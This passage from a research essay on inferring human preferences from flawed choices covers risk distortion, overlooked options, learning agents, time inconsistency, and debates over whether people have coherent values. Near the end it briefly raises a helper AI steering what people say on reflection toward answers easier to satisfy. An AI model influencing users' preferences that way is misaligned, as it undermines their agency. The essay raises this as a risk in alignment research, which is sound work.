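The same pattern appeared when people stacked cups with a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points for certain. An unstable one earned 105 points if it stood, but it collapsed 80 percent of the time, so it was worth 21 points on average. Ten people each had ten practice trials and then built a tower with each version of the robot. They built the stable tower in 75 percent of trials. The robot that used prospect theory got in their way less, and they finished sooner.

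Kwon and colleagues gave both models the rewards, so they tested how well the models predict behavior, not how well they infer values. To see how the inference could go wrong, suppose a driver stops when there is a 5 percent chance of a $500 ticket. Driving on would cost $25 on average, so an observer who assumes the driver weighs the odds correctly will conclude that being on time is worth less than $25 to them. But if the driver treats 5 percent as if it were 20 percent, the observer can conclude only that being on time is worth less than $100.

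The noise view would underestimate how much cautious people want the things they don't take risks for, and the bounded-agency view probably would too. The bounded-agency view assumes that people maximize expected utility given their beliefs, so it could explain someone's caution at a traffic light by a false belief about that light or by a strong dislike of tickets. If the person overweights small chances everywhere, a general dislike of losses is likely to be a shorter description than a separate false belief for each situation.

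An explicit bias model can include the distorted weights, but it may treat reasonable caution as an error. A driver who couldn't pay a $500 ticket has a good reason to stop. Choosing a sure 20 points over a gamble that averages 21 is also hard to call a serious mistake when someone builds only one tower. To tell caution from error, the observer could vary the size of the ticket and the odds separately. A driver who still stops to avoid a 5 percent chance of a $10 ticket, when being late would cost much more, is probably misjudging the odds rather than protecting their savings.

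### Overlooked options

People can't choose an option they haven't noticed. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't see the cheaper, larger bag next to it. An observer who thinks the shopper saw both bags will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

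If the shopper saw only the expensive bag, buying it doesn't show which of the two they prefer. But if the observer assumes that the shopper saw both and picks their favorite 80 percent of the time, each purchase is 4-to-1 evidence that they prefer the expensive one. After ten such purchases, the observer's odds are about a million to one.

Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors in four grids where a person walks to a goal past lava. The person considered one set of routes, but the observer assumed a different set. The researchers then measured how much less reward a robot earned than one that knew which routes the person had considered.

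| Routes the observer assumed | Average loss |
|---|---|
| All the routes the person considered and others, including a better one | 0.228 |
| Some of the routes the person considered and others, including a better one | 2.059 |
| Some of the routes the person considered and others, but none better than the person's choice | −0.001 |

The median loss was zero in every case, so the mistake usually made no difference. The high average in the second row comes from a few very large losses, the worst of which was 24.7. These can happen when a person considers only bad routes and takes the least bad one. If the observer's list leaves out the routes that the person rejected, the chosen route may be the worst on the list. The observer then infers that the person wants a long walk through lava, which is the opposite of the truth.

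Freedman and colleagues suggest that observers should err toward assuming too many options. A list that includes everything the person considered will usually contain something worse than what they chose, which limits how wrong the inference can be. But the peanut example shows that a long list has a drawback too. Freedman and colleagues picked most of the option sets at random, and they acknowledge that real people overlook options less randomly. The robot lost 0.666 in one test where the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, although a route that avoided the lava and never reached the goal would have been better.

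All three views have to assume something about what the person noticed. Kosoy's measure compares the person with every simple policy, including those that pick the cheaper bag, so it also risks inferring a taste for the packaging. But it can also explain the purchases by assuming the shopper believes there is no other bag. The penalty for being 99 percent sure of this, starting from even odds, is 2.3 bits, while a taste for flashy packaging might take 5 bits to describe. In that case the measure would favor the right explanation by about 6 to 1, as long as the shopper never looks at the other bag. Handing the shopper both bags would show which explanation is right.

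### People who are still learning what they like

Someone who has just moved to a city tries restaurants they turn out to dislike. An observer who assumes the person already knows which restaurants they like will mistake these experiments for preferences.

Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, had an observer infer the rewards of simulated people in a five-by-five grid that contained a hole and two rewards. There were 25 possible combinations of rewards, and the observer initially gave the right one a probability of 4 percent. The observer then watched 181 attempts by a person who was learning from experience. When the observer assumed that the person already knew what they were doing, that probability ended up barely above 4 percent.

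Accounting for learning helped even when the observer had the details wrong. Giles and Chan varied how much the simulated person's learning relied on final outcomes versus their own estimates along the way. For a person halfway between the two, the observer assigned the right answer a probability of at least 20 percent across most of the range of assumptions. Chan and colleagues similarly found that assuming the right kind of bias at the wrong strength is often good enough.

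A learner's choices can reveal more about their preferences than an expert's. Suppose that two buttons each give an apple or a banana with equal probability. An expert knows that the buttons are the same, so we can't infer from their choice which fruit they like. A learner who presses the left button, gets a banana and switches to the right button probably wanted an apple. Giles and Chan found that learners were more informative in several of their simulations, mainly when the simulated people chose erratically or the outcomes depended heavily on chance. They have not tested this with real people.

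*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* proves what an observer can and can't infer if the person's average loss from bad choices shrinks toward zero. Finding a good option is easy, because the observer can assume the person likes whatever they chose last. Suppose each lunch is worth between 0 and 1, and a newcomer loses 100 points in total over 10,000 lunches compared with always eating at the best place. An observer who copies each previous choice will lose at most 101 points.

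However, no method can reliably recover how much such a person values the other options. The newcomer may have stopped going to the second-best and the worst restaurant equally early, so if the best one closes, the observer won't know which of the others to suggest. The observer can do better if the person keeps making Boltzmann errors while their estimates of the rewards improve, because the share of visits to each restaurant then reveals how good it is. This requires a known β and a fixed total for the rewards. The paper leaves open whether there is also a guarantee on how closely the observer can predict this person's choice probabilities.

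These results fit the bounded-agency view, which allows for errors that disappear in the long run. An observer who sees only the first month could still be badly wrong about people's values. The remedy is to let people practice before recording their choices, or to watch how the choices change. Neither will help with the lunch walker's lapses, because they don't fade.

### The twenty decisions again

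In the 20 health decisions, the person lapsed only the three times someone offered a donut. This example shows how similarly the noise view and the bounded-agency view treat recurring lapses.

On the noise view, "health" fits the record best with an error rate of 15 percent, which gives these exact choices a probability of 0.85¹⁷ × 0.15³, or about 1 in 4,700. "Health, except donuts" explains them with no errors, so it gives them a probability of 1. The difference is log₂ 4,700 ≈ 12.2 bits. On the bounded-agency view, with all patterns of answers weighted equally, the difference was 10.4 bits.

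The conclusion depends on how many bits it takes to add "except donuts" to the goal.

| Length of "except donuts" | Noise view | Bounded-agency view |
|---|---|---|
| 5 bits | Wants the donuts, 147 to 1 | Wants the donuts, 42 to 1 |
| 11 bits | Wants the donuts, 2.3 to 1 | Lapsed, 1.5 to 1 |
| 15 bits | Lapsed, 7 to 1 | Lapsed, 24 to 1 |

The views disagree only if the length is between 10.4 and 12.2 bits, and even this gap is little reason to prefer either. An observer on the noise view who assumed a 15 percent error rate for both goals would find a difference of only 7.5 bits, because if the person wanted health except donuts, they would have made fewer errors than that rate predicts.

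The two views agree more closely as the number of decisions grows. For 200 decisions and 30 donuts, the differences are 122 and 119 bits, so the evidence that the person wants the donuts gets stronger under both views, unless the bounded-agency view gives simpler policies more weight.

So far, every decision has mattered equally. If each of the 17 other decisions is instead worth 10 points and refusing a donut is worth 1, a policy that does as well as this person must get all 17 right but can accept or refuse each donut. Only 2³ = 8 patterns qualify. The difference between the goals falls from 10.4 bits to 3, so an observer who needs 5 bits to describe the exception will now conclude that the person wants health and lapsed. If refusing a donut is worth 10 and the other decisions are worth 1 each, more than 850,000 patterns do at least as well, and the difference rises to 19.7 bits.

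A noise model with a single error rate gives 12.2 bits in both cases, because its error rate doesn't depend on the stakes. The Boltzmann formula includes the stakes, and with the best-fitting β it gives about 4.4 bits for the unimportant donuts and 20 for the important ones. The bounded-agency view therefore makes it easier to treat small lapses as errors, but not by much. On either view, each donut adds at least one bit if the person never refuses, so a few more unimportant donuts would outweigh a 5-bit exception.

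The views differ more over mistakes that are hard to avoid. Suppose one of the decisions is which combination of medicines to take, and finding the best one would mean checking about a million possibilities. With a coefficient of one on the logarithm of time, the bounded form of Kosoy's measure adds 20 bits to the complexity of any policy that does this. Such policies then have about a millionth of the weight they would otherwise have, so the measure barely penalizes the person for choosing a slightly worse combination. A Boltzmann model would count the mistake according to how much it harmed the person's health, no matter how hard it was to avoid.

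Refusing a donut takes hardly any thought, so the bounded form can't explain the lapses in this example as a result of limited computation. It could also lead us to mistake indifference for limited computation. Someone who doesn't care about their health will skip the calculation too, and their choice of medicine will look the same as if they cared but couldn't work out the answer.

### Errors and views compared

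The entries for the bounded-agency view come from its definitions and from small worked examples, since nobody has tested it on people.

| Error | Noise view | Explicit-bias view | Bounded-agency view | Helpful observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present bias and temptation | Infers a taste for whatever tempts the person most often | Can be right if the model includes temptation, but may explain away a real taste | Undecided, or infers a taste if the exception is short to describe | Which options the person wants to have available later |
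| False belief | Infers a dislike of what the person wrongly rules out | Right if the model includes the belief and there is evidence for it | Allows for it at a small cost in bits, unless it takes the beliefs as known | What the person does after hearing the truth |
| Short look-ahead | Infers little interest in distant rewards | Right with roughly the right horizon, but may confuse it with impatience | Excuses it only if looking further takes a lot of computation | Whether the choice changes when the reward is one step closer |
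| Habit | Infers a taste for the usual option | Right if the model includes habits | Finds little evidence of any goal | Choices in a new place |
| Addiction | Infers that the substance is worth having | Needs past use in the state, and a reason for not quitting | Needs past use in the state, and may still infer a taste | Choices after a long time without the substance |
| Distorted risk and loss | Underestimates what the person gives up to be safe | Right if the model includes the distortion, but may treat sensible caution as a bias | Probably infers a strong dislike of losses | Choices in which the odds and the amounts vary separately |
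| Overlooked options | Infers a taste for whatever the person noticed | Right if the model includes what the person noticed | Allows for it at a small cost in bits, if the person never looks | What the person does when someone points out the option |
| Still learning | Counts experiments as tastes | Mostly right if the model includes some form of learning | Right in the long run, but an early record may mislead it | How choices change with practice |

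## Whether an inconsistent person has one set of values to find

An observer who calls a choice an error has to suppose that the person really values something else. That is easy to accept when a household pays for an expensive energy tariff although another company sells the same energy for less. It is harder to accept in an experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, who gave some students a coffee mug and asked what price they would sell it for, and asked other students how much money they would take instead of a mug. The median answers were $7.12 and $3.12, although both groups were deciding whether to go home with a mug or with money. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, agree that the gap seems irrational, but point out that this doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

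All three views assume that an inconsistent person has one set of values, a utility function hidden behind random slips, the listed biases or a partly competent policy. If a person has no settled value for the mug, we can't find one by modeling their errors better.

### Kosoy's defense

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy rejects the objection that humans have no utility function. She suspects that much of the behavioral research behind this objection doesn't replicate. Her main argument is that people change their behavior when they learn that it is irrational, unless the mistake is too small to be worth the effort. They would have no reason to change if the irrational behavior were part of what they wanted. She also argues that asking what is good for us presupposes that we have values.

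Kosoy treats coherence theorems as some evidence that expected utility is correct, but not as proof. These theorems prove that anyone whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions acts as if maximizing expected utility. She gives more weight to the large body of successful work built on expected utility, including game theory and control theory.

The statistician Leonard Savage changed his mind in just the way Kosoy describes. He considered two choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais.

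| Choice | Safer gamble | Riskier gamble |
|---|---|---|
| A | $500,000 for certain | 10% chance of $2,500,000, 89% chance of $500,000, 1% chance of nothing |
| B | 11% chance of $500,000 | 10% chance of $2,500,000 |

Savage preferred the safer gamble in A and the riskier one in B. If winning nothing has a utility of zero, his preference in A means that 0.11u($500,000) is greater than 0.10u($2,500,000), and his preference in B means the opposite. Savage then imagined each gamble as a lottery with 100 tickets and saw that, in both choices, only 11 tickets mattered. He decided that he wouldn't swap a certain $500,000 for a 10 in 11 chance of $2,500,000, so he switched to the safer gamble in B and felt he had corrected an error.

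Infante and colleagues point out that Savage settled the conflict by turning to a third choice he felt more confident about. Someone else might have trusted their intuition about B and switched to the riskier gamble in A. Kosoy's argument is therefore good evidence that people want to be consistent, but there can be more than one way to become so. Similarly, asking what is good for us presupposes that some things matter to us, but not that they form a single ranking.

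### A game between selves

Kosoy has sketched an alternative for time inconsistency that drops the single utility function. The person has a different reward function in every state, so r(s, t) is the value they give to state t when they are in state s. With ten states, the observer has to learn 100 numbers instead of ten. A different player controls the action in each state, and value learning aims at a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only their own choice.

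Suppose one player controls the start of the lunch walk, another controls the shop door, and both are impatient. The player at the door would pick the donut, so the player at the start takes the side street. A sophisticated walker already does this, so a helper who aimed at the equilibrium would improve lunch only for a naive walker. If there were no side street, the helper would have to accept the donut.

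In one version of Kosoy's proposal, the learner finds out in each state how good all the earlier states look from there. In the afternoon, for example, the walker would rate the lunch. Kosoy suggests trying to prove that such a learner gets close to an equilibrium, meaning that no player could gain more than a small amount by switching strategies.

Even a perfect equilibrium can be bad for every player. Suppose that on each of ten days a donut gives +4 immediately and −6 the next day, and that the person gives all later days half weight. Eating today's donut scores 4 − 3 = 1, so they eat one every day. But on the first day, each of the nine later donuts scores 0.5 × (4 − 6) = −1, so the whole series scores 1 − 9 = −8. On the other days the person also suffers from the previous day's donut, so those days' players would be better off too if nobody had eaten any. Kosoy notes that equilibria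 of this game are always optimal if the players share the same rewards, but then the person is not inconsistent.

### The agent inside the shell

Many economists treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without those mistakes. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification. According to Infante and colleagues, it implies that each person contains a perfectly rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped in a psychological shell with poor attention, memory and self-control. Psychologists can explain many of these faults, but nobody has given a psychological explanation of the agent.

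Infante and colleagues illustrate the problem with Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. They imagine SuperReasoner, who is like Joe but has Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and all the available information. SuperReasoner knows exactly how fruit would affect his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If these facts don't settle which is better for him, he can follow his inclination to take whatever is at the front without making any error of reasoning. So even if we removed all of Joe's limitations, we might not find a hidden preference between cake and fruit.

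One possible defense is that the inner agent is the slow, reflective part of the mind, which psychologists often distinguish from a fast, automatic part. Infante and colleagues reply that the reflective part evolved later, as an addition to the automatic one. They see no reason to expect the reflective part to produce consistent preferences by itself.

The criticism applies most directly to explicit bias models. Evans and colleagues start with a planner that has a utility function and add impatience and false beliefs, so removing these flaws leaves an inner rational agent. Han Bleichrodt, Jose Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker suggest a similar method. In their example, a doctor has an unconscious patient who once answered survey questions about risky treatments. The doctor fits prospect theory to the answers, then removes the distortion of probabilities and the extra weight on losses.

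Infante and colleagues object that the patient knew the probabilities from the survey, so there is no false belief to correct. They don't object if the doctor is only *regularizing* the data, which means making them consistent enough to act on. Similarly, an economist who maps unemployment may have to assign one home to someone with two addresses, but wouldn't claim to have discovered where that person really lives.

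Kosoy's measure doesn't describe an inner reasoner, so it partly avoids the criticism. However, she attributes some errors to influences outside the cognitive algorithm, and those influences look a lot like a shell.

The criticism is weaker when the error is a false belief or an overlooked option. SuperReasoner would know that the café is open and would notice the cheaper bag of peanuts, so it makes sense to ask what a person would choose without the error. It makes less sense to ask what a mug is worth to someone who is neither gaining nor losing it.

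### Replies from behavioral welfare economics

*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. An economist can compare Joe's preferences with a standard of coherence without assuming that he contains an inner agent who meets it. This answers the psychological objection, but a coherent person could value the mug at either price. *On the Econ within*, the reply to Hausman by Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), acknowledges that Hausman doesn't fully endorse the approach they criticize.

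Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, do not rely on hidden preferences. They rank x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, describes someone whose selling price for an object varies from $3 to $5 depending on how the decision is presented. He concludes that the object is worth at least $3 and at most $5 to them, and accepts the remaining ambiguity.

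By this standard, we can't rank the two lunches for a walker who orders from the café in advance but takes the donut at the door. Bernheim and Rangel narrow such gaps by ignoring choices that people make when they misunderstand their options. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes step in front of a car because they looked the wrong way, so we can't infer that they want to be hit. They define a mistake as a choice made under suspect conditions that contradicts choices made under good ones. They treat an addict's choices near drug cues as suspect, because neuroscientists have evidence that these cues disrupt the brain's predictions of reward.

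The lunch walker may understand the donut perfectly well. Some would trust the advance order because the walker makes it at a distance from temptation, while others would trust the choice at the door because the walker can fully appreciate the donut only there. Asking the walker in advance which choice to respect won't help, since the answer is also a choice made at a distance. The observer can't just follow the more common choice either, because people may understand their options best in rare circumstances.

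Bernheim and Rangel also consider a multi-self Pareto criterion, which ranks one plan above another only if the person prefers it from the viewpoint of every moment. It can't rank the options for a single lunch, but it does rank ten days without donuts above ten days with them, which the equilibrium could not achieve. But people can't choose their past, so their choices don't reveal how they rate it. When Bernheim and Rangel allow for every possible attitude to the past, the best spending plan is the one the person favors at the first moment. An observer whose records began at the shop door would therefore conclude that eating the donut is best.

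Bernheim now doubts that people have true preferences. He thinks they weigh the different parts of their experience only when they have to make a choice or answer a question. He still defers to their choices if they understand the consequences. For example, if Norma picks a yellow box because she wrongly remembers that it contains bananas, he would treat her choice of box as a mistake, but not her liking for bananas.

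Bernheim also shows why an accurate model of choice may not be enough to determine what is good for someone. Suppose people choose the x with the highest s(x) among the options for which u(x) exceeds some threshold. One economist says that u measures how good an option is and s measures how eye-catching it is, while another says the reverse. They agree about every choice but disagree about welfare, just as two planner–reward pairs can produce the same policy with different rewards.

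Robert Sugden, one of the critics of the inner rational agent, would rather judge policies by the opportunities they give people. A helper who followed this principle would keep both lunches available. *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (Bernheim, 2021) answers Sugden's criticisms and argues that his alternative has limitations too. The principle seems a poor fit for someone who would pay to have donuts taken off the menu.

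### Several values and no fixed exchange rate

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct their preferences from values such as health, beauty and honesty. In this model, a person evaluates the options by each value separately, weighs the values against one another as far as they can, and then decides. The weighing may depend on context and may leave some options unranked.

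Suppose the donut scores +10 for pleasure and −10 for health, and the café scores −10 for pleasure and +20 for health. If health has a weight of w and pleasure has a weight of 1 − w, then

donut = 10 − 20w and café = −10 + 30w

The café is better if w, the weight on health, is above 0.4. The walker might give health a weight of 0.6 when ordering in advance and 0.3 when they can smell the donuts. An observer with a model of temptation would treat 0.6 as the true weight. But the walker may have a range of weights from 0.3 to 0.6 rather than one true weight.

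Some choices remain hard even in a calm moment. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who can either stay in a democracy and risk poverty or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. If the two options were equal in value, adding $100 a year to either one would make the person prefer it, but it might well not. A single utility function can't represent such a choice, because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

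The coherence theorems that Kosoy cites assume that a person can compare any two options. The usual argument for this assumption is that a person who can't might accept a series of trades that leaves them worse off. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that a person can avoid this by never accepting something worse than an offer they have already turned down.

They think learning a reward function suits only narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against one another. A general-purpose AI assistant should instead follow norms that suit its role, and the people affected should negotiate those norms. Such an assistant could warn the walker about the afternoon without calculating the donut's exact utility. People would still have to agree on whether a good assistant would ever hide the donuts.

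### Errors that people would correct on reflection

One way to tell errors from values is to count a choice as an error if the person would correct it on reflection. This is a normative assumption, but a fairly modest one, since the person judges their own choices.

Fred, who smokes every day and wants to quit, is the easiest case. On reflection he rejects his smoking, so it is an error. Kosoy's argument about changing behavior fits him less well, because he already knows smoking is bad for him and still smokes. If we judged only by whether he stops, we would have to count cigarettes among the things he values. Bernheim accepts that addiction is a problem, but relies on evidence about the brain as well as regret.

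Suppose someone has refused cake for twenty years and regrets it. By the same criterion, the dieting was the error. An observer who models impatience as the only bias can't reach this conclusion, because impatience can explain eating cake as a lapse but not refusing it. Bernheim similarly notes that people often regret having worked too hard, and he wonders whether economists who favor far-sighted plans are just workaholics who think everyone should be like them. To apply the criterion fairly, an observer needs a model in which people can give the future too much weight as well as too little.

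The dieter may also regret different things at different times of day, such as the diet at four o'clock and the cake at midnight. In the snack study by Read and van Leeuwen, workers were more likely to choose an unhealthy snack for the following week if they chose in the late afternoon than if they chose after lunch, even when the snack would arrive at the same time of day. This was probably because they were hungrier in the afternoon.

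Finally, suppose a person tells their doctor they regret eating donuts, tells a friend they regret dieting, and is sincere both times. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly construct their preferences through interaction, and that it is unclear which of their several layers of preference has authority. If so, reflection has no single result for an observer to find. The observer could borrow Bernheim and Rangel's approach and accept only corrections that the person makes no matter who asks. Fred's wish to quit would probably pass this test, but the regret about donuts would not.

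The problem is worse if the helper is the one asking, because it could encourage whichever answer is easier to satisfy. *Constructive Alignment* warns that a standard based only on satisfying expressed preferences can't distinguish respecting people's agency from influencing what they want. Kosoy's plan avoids this by considering the user only as they were before the machine influenced them, but then the machine couldn't learn from any reflection it had prompted.

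### Using reflection in the three views

A noise model can include reflection by treating it as another choice with a higher β. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly favor giving more weight to decisions that people make after longer deliberation. Suppose β is 0.1 at the shop door and 1 when the walker thinks carefully. Three considered judgments for the café then outweigh a record of eight donuts and two café meals, because 3 × 1 is more than the donuts' lead of 6 × 0.1. But after a hundred walks with the same share of donuts, that lead grows to 60 × 0.1 = 6, which is more than 3, and the model again infers a taste for donuts.

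An explicit bias model could use reflection better, because it can treat a correction as evidence of a flaw instead of one more choice to count. The observer would need to know what the person chose, what they thought of it after the consequences, and whether they would choose it again. To detect unstable judgments, the observer should ask at different times and have different people ask. The questions should also cover choices that look sensible, such as dieting, or the observer will find only the errors they expected.

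Kosoy's measure uses the person's whole policy, which includes what they would do after someone pointed out a mistake. Records of ordinary behavior rarely show this, so the observer would have to point out some mistakes and see how the person responded. In the example of 20 health decisions, "health" and "health, except donuts" had the same score. If the person looked back at their three donuts and refused donuts from then on, "health" would become the better explanation. If they regretted the donuts but accepted the next one, as Fred does with cigarettes, the tie would remain, because the formula gives no special weight to regret.
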